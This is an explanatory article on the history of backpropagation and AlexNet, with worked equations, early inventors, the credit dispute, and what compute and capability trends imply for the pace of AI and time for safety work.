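# Backpropagation, AlexNet and what the history of deep learning says about the pace of AI

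## The two milestones and why they matter to the debate about AI risk

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Almost all of today's generative AI, including chatbots and image generators, uses it, and most accounts of its rise focus on two events. First, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to change each adjustable number in a neural network so that the network makes smaller mistakes. Others had found versions of it earlier, but this four-page letter to the journal *Nature* made it widely known. Then, 26 years later, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a network that won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most researchers in computer vision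 then switched to neural networks.

AlexNet learned by backpropagation, which Hsu (2025) calls "foundational to deep learning today" in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history from the Computer History Museum. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, use far bigger networks, other designs and much more data, but they still train with backpropagation.

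Both events are now evidence in the debate about how fast AI improves, and therefore about how long people have to make it safe.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Each unit multiplies each value it receives from other units by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed curve. For example, if the values 1, 0.5 and 0 arrive over connections with weights of 2, −1 and 3, the total is 1.5. The curve that Rumelhart and his co-authors used squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1, and it turns 1.5 into about 0.82. The unit then passes this number on to other units.

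The units are arranged in layers. An input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and an output layer holds the answer, such as a score for each possible label. One or more layers of hidden units sit between them. The label "bicycle" on a photograph specifies the correct output but not the correct values of the hidden units. The training procedure has to determine those, which, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it, amounts to deciding what the hidden units should represent.

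Training starts from small random weights, so the first answers are worthless. The network then works through the training data, which are examples with their right answers. For a language model, the right answer is mostly the next piece of text, so nobody has to label it by hand. After each pass, or each batch of examples, the program computes the error, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The 1986 letter used half the sum of the squared differences, so an output of 0.8 where the answer should be 1 adds ½ × 0.2², or 0.02. Other formulas are common now, but they serve the same purpose.

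Gradient descent reduces the error step by step, much as a walker in thick fog might find low ground by feeling the slope underfoot, taking a small step in the steepest downhill direction, and repeating. Each position in this landscape stands for one setting of all the weights, and the height of the ground is the error. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The program nudges every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process many times. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

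In this picture, a walker who only ever goes downhill may end up in a hollow well above the valley floor. Rumelhart and colleagues called this the most obvious drawback of their procedure. They reported that it rarely did much harm in practice, and that they had met bad hollows only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections opened paths around the barriers. The analogy with hills is of limited help here, because the landscape of a real network has as many dimensions as the network has weights.

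A low error on the training data proves little by itself, since a network with enough weights can memorise its examples. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as test data and judge the network on those. In one of the 1986 experiments, the network learned 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom in two families and then got the remaining four right, though four is a very small test. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on 1.3 million photographs and reported their error rates on separate test images. Their network had 60 million parameters, compared with fewer than a thousand in the family network. Most claims about what AI systems can do still rest on the same practice, using fixed sets of test problems, called benchmarks, to compare systems.

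### Compute, orders of magnitude and doubling times

Researchers count these multiplications and additions in FLOP. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one basic arithmetic step on a number such as 0.5. The three-connection unit above needed three multiplications and two additions, or five FLOP, before the curve was applied. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026), is a review of the evidence that grew out of an intergovernmental summit at Bletchley in the UK. It puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

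Ratios matter more than differences for numbers this large. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude above 10^25. A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, training compute of 10^26 FLOP grows to 5 × 10^26 after one year and 2.5 × 10^27 after two. The training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, since 2020.

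Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. It appears as a straight line on a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a tenfold increase. Much of the argument over the history of AI is about whether some set of points stays on such a line, jumps above it or falls below it.

### Inputs, measured capability and effects on the world

"AI progress" can mean at least three things, and they need not move together.

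The inputs (compute, data, money and researchers' time) are the easiest to count, but even these grow at different rates. The compute in a leading training run has grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the compute in a single run cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever.

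Measured capability means scores on tests, and how fast it seems to grow depends on the scale. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that feature gained about 6 points a year. Compute has been multiplying by a fixed factor while the index has been adding a fixed amount, so people can find a chart to support calling progress either "exponential" or "linear". A score shows fairly reliably which of two models is better, but it is a much worse measure of how much better.

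METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to get around this with a measure in human units. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Hours are easier to interpret than index points, though the result still depends on which tasks go into the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the trend was somewhat sensitive to that choice, and that the human times for 26 of its 31 longest tasks were estimated rather than measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* raises a related worry. The three measures on which it found a speed-up lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where companies have concentrated their training. Progress in skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

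The third thing is AI's effect on the world, including jobs, science, the economy and security. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of these effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI, like electricity and the internet, can be transformative and still "normal". The two milestones fit the distinction well enough. AlexNet improved a test score in 2012, but the general public first encountered generative AI on a large scale with ChatGPT, ten years later.

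As of December 2026, the most recent measurements come from METR and the AI companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

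Models succeed half the time at tasks of a day or more, yet they fail at half of the two-to-four-hour jobs in a laboratory that builds them, partly because the tasks differ. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, so the average hides a wide spread. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, that real work is messier, and that the gap between the two is widening. The OpenAI data support the first two points. Whether the gap will keep widening is harder to tell from a few months of figures, and the agents' success rate on these tasks doubled between March and October.

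### Steady growth, sudden jumps or long delays

Forecasting AI progress from the history of deep learning depends on what shape that history has. It might show steady growth, in which case the best guess about next year is the trend of recent years. It might also show sudden jumps, or long delays in which a good idea produced little until something else caught up. The same two milestones can suggest any of these. Someone who looks at the 2012 contest sees a jump, while someone who starts from 1986 sees a method that waited a quarter of a century. Hsu explains the wait by arguing that neural networks needed two things from outside AI, large collections of data from the web and cheap computing power from graphics chips. A chart of computing power over the same years may show neither a jump nor a delay.

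The answer affects how much time there is for safety work, which includes finding out whether a model has dangerous abilities or aims and writing rules for its use. If growth is steady, the time needed to reach a given time horizon depends mostly on the doubling time. Going from the 27-hour time horizon to 2,000 hours, about one working year, would require a little over six doublings. These would take just under two years at one doubling every 3.6 months, but more than three and a half years at one every seven months, the rate METR originally found for 2019 to 2025. The calculation shows how much of the disagreement about dates can come from the doubling time alone. It isn't a forecast, since neither rate is guaranteed to hold.

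Jumps would cause a different problem, because tests on this year's model would give little warning about next year's, and safeguards that suit one might fail on the other. Delays may be reassuring for planning purposes, but a delay that ends when a missing ingredient turns up can look like a jump to anyone who wasn't tracking that ingredient.

The trend could also bend upwards because AI starts to do the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the models of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly thanks to help from AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes the worry that each model helps to build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to check that the new model is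 safe before it too starts helping with the research. Cotra (2026) observed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The evidence for this is too thin to support the conclusion. METR estimated a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. It also notes that recent gains came alongside huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

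### Milestones

Hsu is the source for most of these dates.

- **1958:** Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presents the perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights.
- **1969:** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks.
- **1970:** Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, sets out the modern form of backpropagation, with no reference to neural networks.
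- **1986:** Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish their letter in *Nature*.
- **Late 1980s:** Yann LeCun uses backpropagation to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, to read handwritten digits.
- **2007:** Nvidia releases CUDA, a system for programming its graphics chips (GPUs) to do general calculations.
- **2009:** Fei-Fei Li's group completes ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The contest based on it starts the next year.
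- **2011:** DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland that learned on GPUs, wins four image-recognition contests.
- **2012:** AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest.
- **2017:** Researchers at Google introduce the transformer, the network design behind most large language models.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2024:** OpenAI releases the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

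## Backpropagation in 1986 and its earlier inventors

### The problem of hidden units

Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron could learn from examples, but it could adjust only one layer of weights. Each unit output 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passed a threshold, and 0 otherwise. When an output was wrong, a simple rule shifted that unit's weights in the direction that would correct it. If one layer of adjustable weights can do a task, this rule is guaranteed to find weights that work.

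Rosenblatt's machines also had units between the input and the output, but their incoming weights stayed fixed. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) describes these weights as random. Rumelhart and colleagues described them as set by hand, and did not count the units as true hidden units because they learned nothing. The perceptron rule could not train these units because it requires the correct output for each unit it adjusts, and training data provide that only for output units. Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating errors" to the middle layer in 1962 and tried some rules of thumb, but he never had a general method.

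In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert worked out which tasks a network with no trainable hidden units cannot do. The best-known example is exclusive or (XOR), where the output should be 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit could do this with weights a and b, turning on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must turn on when either input alone is 1, so a and b must each be greater than t. It must stay off when both inputs are 1, so a + b must be no more than t. But if t is zero or more and a and b are each greater than t, their sum must also be greater than t, so no such weights exist.

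One hidden unit is enough to get around this. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams give a solution in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a chapter in the book *Parallel Distributed Processing* and a longer companion to their *Nature* letter. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. The totals for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so an output threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer every time.

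Minsky and Papert had pointed out that a large enough layer of hidden units, with the right weights, can produce any required output, but nobody had a reliable way to find those weights. They suspected that many-layered perceptrons would prove "sterile", although they also called testing this suspicion an important research problem.

The threshold was part of the difficulty. If a unit can only output 0 or 1, a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Units that output their weighted sums unchanged would have a slope, but extra layers of them would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A unit's output therefore has to vary smoothly with its total, but not in a straight line. Bernard Widrow, who trained single-layer networks at Stanford in the early 1960s and then failed for years to train two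 layers at once, said in a later interview that everyone's units had been too sharp for backpropagation to work.

### The forward and backward passes

The *Nature* letter sets out the method in nine equations. For a unit i that feeds a unit j in a later layer, yᵢ is the output of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and xⱼ is the total input to unit j.

(1) xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ

(2) yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

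The symbol Σᵢ means "add up over every unit i that feeds j". Equation (2) is the formula for the squeezing curve described earlier, known as the logistic curve. Each unit can also have a bias, an adjustable number that shifts its total up or down and does the job of a threshold. The program treats it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The forward pass applies (1) and (2) to each layer in turn until it reaches the output units, whose desired values are dⱼ. The error is then

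(3) E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all output units and all training cases.

The backward pass works out how E depends on each weight. The expression ∂E/∂w stands for the slope of E with respect to w, which is one entry in the gradient. The only calculus needed is the chain rule: if w affects x, x affects y and y affects E, then the slope of E with respect to w is the product of the three slopes along the way. For an output unit and a single training case, equation (3) gives

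(4) ∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − dⱼ

The slope of the logistic curve happens to be yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), so the next step back is

(5) ∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

This is the error signal of unit j. Because xⱼ is a weighted sum, a small change in wⱼᵢ changes xⱼ by yᵢ times as much. Therefore

(6) ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ · yᵢ

That takes care of the weights into the output layer. For a hidden unit i, the letter adds up its effects on every unit that it feeds:

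(7) ∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ · wⱼᵢ

Equation (7) solves the problem of hidden units. The training data do not include the correct output for unit i, but the equation gives the effect on the error of a small change in that output, which is all gradient descent needs. Once the program has ∂E/∂yᵢ, it can apply (5) and (6) to unit i, then (7) to the layer before, and so on back to the input.

The simplest way to use the gradient is to change each weight by a small multiple of its slope, in the downhill direction:

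(8) Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Rumelhart and his co-authors added up the slopes over all the training cases before making each change. They also used a refinement now known as momentum:

(9) Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t−1)

Here t is the number of sweeps through the training cases, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous change carries over. With α at 0.9, a constant slope eventually produces steps ten times as long as those from equation (8), while a slope that keeps changing sign produces steps that partly cancel. This helps in a long, narrow ravine, where plain gradient descent bounces between the steep sides and makes little progress along the floor. In the companion chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues reported that they reached the same solutions without momentum, but more slowly.

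If the starting weights are all equal, hidden units in the same layer receive identical error signals, change identically and never become different. Small random starting weights prevent this problem. Hinton recalled in an interview that the problem was his first objection when Rumelhart described the method to him in 1982.

### A worked example

The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Suppose it has logistic units and no biases, with an input of 1, a first weight of 0.5, a second weight of 1.0 and a target of 1.

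In the forward pass the hidden unit's total is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the logistic curve turns this into 0.622. The output unit's total is 0.622 × 1.0 = 0.622, which becomes an output of 0.651. The error is ½ × (0.651 − 1)², or about 0.0610. The backward pass then takes six short steps:

| Quantity | Equation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for the output | (4) | 0.651 − 1 | −0.349 |
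| Error signal of the output unit | (5) | −0.349 × 0.651 × 0.349 | −0.0794 |
| **Slope for the second weight** | (6) | −0.0794 × 0.622 | **−0.0494** |
| Slope for the hidden unit's output | (7) | −0.0794 × 1.0 | −0.0794 |
| Error signal of the hidden unit | (5) | −0.0794 × 0.622 × 0.378 | −0.0187 |
| **Slope for the first weight** | (6) | −0.0187 × 1 | **−0.0187** |

(The results come from unrounded values, so the last digit can differ slightly from the product of the rounded numbers.)

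Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error, and the second weight has more than twice the effect. With a learning rate of 1 and no momentum, the weights become 0.519 and 1.049. On the next forward pass, the output rises from 0.651 to 0.659 and the error falls from 0.0610 to 0.0582. Training repeats the forward pass, backward pass and weight update to reduce the error further.

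The slope for the first weight is smaller partly because it includes an extra factor, the slope of the hidden unit's curve, which is at most 0.25. Multiplying many such factors together can shrink the gradient almost to nothing, which later made networks with many layers hard to train.

### Why one backward pass beats nudging each weight

A more obvious way to get a slope is to change a weight slightly, run the forward pass again and measure the change in error. Raising the second weight from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers the error by about 0.00049. Dividing the change in error by the change in weight gives a slope of about −0.049, which agrees with backpropagation. But every weight needs its own forward pass, so a network with n weights needs n + 1 passes, including the original, to get the whole gradient once. For AlexNet's 60 million weights, that would mean about 60 million forward passes for a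 single update.

Backpropagation computes all the slopes with a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward pass, however many weights there are. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle and quotes a 1982 observation by the mathematician Philip Wolfe. Computing a function and its gradient together, Wolfe noted, usually took about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone, not the n + 1 times commonly assumed for a function of n variables. Griewank's own upper limit for this ratio is 3, counting only multiplications.

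The saving comes from reusing results. In the worked example, the output unit's error signal of −0.0794 was used for both weights. Reuse matters far more in a bigger network. A network with one input, one output and eight hidden layers of ten units each, with every unit connected to all units in the next layer, has 100 million different paths from input to output. A program that applied the chain rule to each path separately would have to follow them all, but the backward pass visits each of the network's 720 connections only once.

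This is a large part of why researchers could later make networks so much bigger. If a network has a million times as many weights, computing one gradient by backpropagation takes roughly a million times as much computation. Nudging each weight in turn would take roughly a trillion times as much, because it would need a million times as many forward passes, each requiring a million times as much computation.

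The method takes little computation only when the end result is a single number, such as the error. Griewank shows that there is no equally efficient way to get separate slopes for many outputs. The method also uses a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the values from the forward pass in reverse order, so the program must either store them or recalculate some of them.

### The two experiments in the letter

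Rumelhart and his co-authors offered two small experiments as evidence that following the gradient produces useful results, since the algebra shows only how to compute the gradient.

The first task was to detect symmetry. The network had six inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to turn its output on when the right half of the pattern mirrored the left half. No single input gives any information about this, so the task needs hidden units. The network had two, and it learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns. Setting its 17 adjustable numbers, including the biases, therefore took more than 90,000 presentations.

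In the network's solution, the weights from the six inputs to one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2, so inputs in mirror positions had equal and opposite weights. The second hidden unit had the same weights with the signs reversed. When the pattern was symmetrical, the inputs' effects cancelled, both hidden units stayed off, and the output unit came on by default. The three sizes of weight were in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2, so the two halves of a pattern could cancel only if they mirrored each other. Any asymmetrical pattern therefore turned on one hidden unit or the other, and either was enough to switch off the output unit. In the companion chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that this was more elegant than any solution they had thought of themselves.

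All 64 patterns were in the training set, so the experiment tested only whether gradient descent could find a solution, not whether the network could handle new inputs. The second experiment began to test that.

The network used the family facts from the previous section, which came from an English and an Italian family tree with 12 people each and the same structure. Each fact had three parts, such as a person's name, "has aunt" and the aunt's name. The network received the first two parts and had to produce the third. It had 24 inputs for the people, 12 for the relationships, three layers of hidden units and 24 outputs, one for each possible answer. Colin has two aunts, so the network had to turn on two outputs when given his name and "has aunt". After 1,500 sweeps of training, it got the four held-back facts right.

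The features the hidden units learned were more interesting than the score. Each person had a separate input, so the data contained no label marking Colin as English or giving his generation. But the 24 inputs fed into only six hidden units, which forced the network to represent people by features they shared. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units didn't encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same representation as their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family helped it with the other. Language models later used the same idea on a much larger scale, with words in place of people.

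Rumelhart and colleagues' strongest claim was about this ability to create useful new features. The experiment supports that claim, at least for a tidy data set of 24 people, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation. In a test in the companion chapter, a network learned 20 short sequences of symbols and then correctly completed four out of five new ones. It completed all five when the experimenters retrained it from different random weights. They also admitted that on small problems the network sometimes found solutions that did not generalise properly.

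The main technical worry was local minima, the hollows in which gradient descent can get stuck. The chapter reports, as the letter does not, that the group had trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and got stuck only twice. They could reliably produce bad local minima on only one problem, adding two binary numbers in a network with the fewest possible hidden units. This was good evidence for small networks but proved nothing about large ones, and the group did not claim otherwise. Hinton had raised local minima as his second objection in 1982. He then worked for more than a year on a rival method of his own, the Boltzmann machine, which uses units that turn on and off at random. It was much slower and also got stuck.

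Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also cautioned that the procedure in its current form was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", although many people in their group were psychologists and the letter refers to "neurone-like units". They still thought the results made it worth looking for a version that was plausible.

### Earlier inventors

Rumelhart worked out the method independently in 1982, but he was far from the first to do so. The table combines the accounts of Griewank and of Schmidhuber, who heads a Swiss AI laboratory and has written about this history for years.

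| Date | Who | What they wanted | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson, Stuart Dreyfus | The best settings for a system that runs through many stages | Became familiar in control theory |
| Mid-1960s | Gerardi Ostrowski | Models of processes in chemical engineering | Publication in 1971 |
| 1967 | Shun-ichi Amari | A network of several layers that could classify patterns | Gradient descent on two layers, by a less efficient method |
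| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Estimates of rounding errors in long calculations | Little response until the late 1980s |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Better statistical forecasts, and a theory of intelligence | A proposal for training neural networks, in print by 1982 |
| 1980 | Bert Speelpenning | Software that produces derivatives automatically | A program that derives the backward pass for other programs |
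| 1985 | David Parker; Yann LeCun | Learning in networks with hidden units | Rumelhart and his co-authors credited both |
| 1987 | Andreas Griewank | An answer to a colleague's challenge | Helped revive the method in numerical computing |

Control theory deals with steering a system over time, such as choosing how hard a rocket's engine should burn at each moment. The effect of a bad choice shows up at the end of the flight, so engineers worked backwards from there, calculating how a small change at each stage would affect the final result. The layers of a neural network correspond to these stages, and the mathematics is nearly the same. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, identifies two differences: the methods of the 1960s did not deal explicitly with connections that skip a stage, and they did not save computation when most of the possible connections were missing.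 He acknowledges that both improvements may have seemed too obvious to mention.

Linnainmaa's version had neither limitation. According to Griewank, the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He wanted to know how much each rounding error in a long calculation would affect the final answer, which is the same problem as finding how much each weight in a network affects its final error. He did not present his method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and he published nothing about it in English until 1976. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes Linnainmaa's master's thesis as apparently the first description of efficient backpropagation for networks of any shape.

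Werbos's claim is the hardest to judge. In *Using Adaptive Dynamic Programming to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, Werbos traces backpropagation to his work in the 1970s, when he needed it for a system that would learn by trial and error. His 1974 thesis contained a proof and many applications to systems other than neural networks. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Schmidhuber (2015) argues that the thesis lacked Linnainmaa's efficient form of backpropagation, but credits Werbos with first applying it to neural networks a few years later.

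Werbos had wanted to do it sooner. He told an interviewer in 1993 that he had the method by about 1971, but that his committee at Harvard first doubted it would work and later judged it too simple for a doctorate. He took it to Minsky, who replied that biologists regarded a neuron as something that either fires or doesn't, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who disagreed. Werbos finally got his degree by applying the method to political forecasting. This is his own account, given two decades later, but the computer scientist Laveen Kanal independently supported the general picture. Kanal recalled that Werbos gave him a copy of the thesis in 1975 and that it got buried under other papers on his desk.

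The table also shows how little researchers in one field knew of work in others. Griewank rediscovered the method in the summer of 1987, the year after the letter in *Nature*, when a colleague asked him for an example of a function whose gradient must take much more computation than the function itself. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) records that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after their own discovery, and that Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it.

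### The dispute over credit

The letter in *Nature* credits Parker and LeCun with independently discovering variants of the procedure. None of its four references is to Kelley, Bryson, Linnainmaa or Werbos. Rumelhart later said that the group perhaps should have searched harder for precursors, but hadn't known there were any.

Schmidhuber mostly objects to what happened afterwards. In his 2015 critique he proposed that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it, and that anyone who reinvents something must say so on learning of the earlier work. He was criticising a review of deep learning that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton published in *Nature* that year. He complained that it discussed backpropagation and cited their own papers on it, but left out most of the people in the table.

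The argument became public again in 2020. Honda had given Hinton a prize, and Schmidhuber accused the company of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's answer: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation". He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know about them. He claimed to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he thought made it popular. He added that press reports calling him the inventor were completely wrong. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) cites a 2018 interview in which he had already confirmed that many people invented the method before 1986.

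The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. In his survey, Schmidhuber also credits the 1986 letter with popularising backpropagation and showing experimentally that useful representations emerge in hidden layers. They still disagree about manners, and about how much a demonstration is worth compared with an invention. Schmidhuber is not a neutral historian, because he argues in the same documents that his own laboratory deserves more credit. But Griewank, who has no stake in neural networks, gives much the same account of the early inventors.

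Schmidhuber is less persuasive when he says that the problem in *Perceptrons* had already been solved. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, trained networks with many layers from 1965. They added layers one at a time, fitted each by regression and then removed the units that didn't help. A 1971 paper described a network with eight layers. The standard history is therefore wrong to say that nobody could train hidden layers before 1986. However, Ivakhnenko and Lapa's procedure did not adjust all the layers together to reduce one final error, which is what backpropagation does and what later systems inherited.

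The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hinton shared with John Hopfield, restarted the argument. Fortune (2024) reported critics' view that the prize overlooked Werbos and Amari. This criticism seems misplaced where backpropagation is concerned. In a mailing-list thread, *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, the physicist Sara Solla pointed out that Hinton's citation was for the Boltzmann machine. The complaint about Amari is stronger against Hopfield's half of the prize, because in 1972 Amari had published a learning version of the kind of network later named after Hopfield. Hinton used the occasion to name Rumelhart as one of his two main mentors, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*.

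### What repeated discovery implies

Backpropagation almost certainly didn't depend on any one person. If Rumelhart had worked on something else in 1982, Parker and LeCun would still have had their versions by 1985, and Werbos's was already in print. Researchers might have lost a year or two, or more if nobody else had produced an equally persuasive demonstration, since invention alone had achieved very little up to then. Hinton has said of his own work that somebody else would have done it.

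It is less clear whether anyone could have hastened it. The mathematics was available by the early 1960s and the efficient general form by 1970, so the field did not lack inventors. The delay is usually attributed to a lack of computing power. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and Minsky later said that computers in 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive for the method.

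That is true of useful applications but not obviously true of the experiments that persuaded people. The family-tree network had 576 connections, excluding biases. At about six arithmetic operations per connection for each fact, 1,500 sweeps through 100 facts take roughly half a billion operations. A large computer of the 1960s could do around 100,000 operations a second, so one run would have taken about an hour and a half. Researchers need many runs to get an experiment right, computer time was expensive, and Werbos, who had the method, had no sponsor. But a determined group with a sympathetic sponsor could probably have published something like the 1986 letter ten years earlier.

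The obstacles in his case were the beliefs that neurons only send 0s and 1s, that gradient descent gets stuck, and that multilayer networks were a dead end. Hinton shared one of these beliefs and resisted the method for a time. He recalled that when he decided to try it properly, he asked his research group for a volunteer to write the program. Nobody volunteered, so he wrote it over a weekend.

An earlier demonstration might not have led to today's AI much sooner, though. Even after 1986, the field needed another quarter of a century, and much more data and computing power, before backpropagation produced AlexNet. Having the idea ten years earlier might only have meant waiting ten years longer for the hardware. The length of the delay also depends on where the count starts. The gap between backpropagation and AlexNet is 26 years counting from Rumelhart, 42 from Linnainmaa and 52 from Kelley,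 and none of these is the uniquely correct figure.

The list of inventors is easy to overinterpret. People searched for precursors because backpropagation became famous, and nobody has searched as hard for the precursors of methods that failed. Some entries look like the same invention only in hindsight. The discoveries of the 1980s also depended partly on shared circumstances, because cheaper computers and renewed interest in neural networks led several people to the same problem at once.

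Backpropagation was also unusually easy to rediscover, because it follows from the chain rule and a graduate student could test it on a toy problem without seeking funding. Such ideas are very hard to hold back. But only a few organisations can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the fact that many people found backpropagation is weak evidence about what would happen if one of those organisations decided to stop.

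## From 1987 to 2011, early successes and a long wait

Within three years of the letter in *Nature*, researchers had used backpropagation to turn English text into speech, classify noisy signals and read handwritten postcodes. Even so, most of the AI field spent the next two decades on other methods. Deep networks were difficult to train, data and computing power were scarce, rival methods often did as well with less effort, and neural networks had a poor reputation. It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered.

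### Speech, signals and postcodes

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, a network that converted English spelling into speech sounds. English spelling mixes rules with exceptions ("brave" and "gave", but "have"), so the task tested whether one network could learn both. NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one. It had 203 inputs, 80 hidden units, 26 outputs and 18,629 weights.

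The training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a first grader. Early in training, the network pronounced all vowels alike and all consonants alike, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes through the text its speech was understandable, and after 50 it got 95% of the sounds right. On the child's next 439 words, which it had not been trained on, it got 78% right. If the mistakes were independent, fewer than three in ten five-letter words would be pronounced with no mistakes.

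Hidden units clearly improved accuracy. On the 1,000 most common English words, a network without hidden units levelled off at 82%, while one with 120 reached 98%. The larger network then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words, most of which it had not been trained on. NETtalk was an impressive demonstration, but commercial speech systems of the time, such as DECtalk, kept using look-up tables and hand-written rules.

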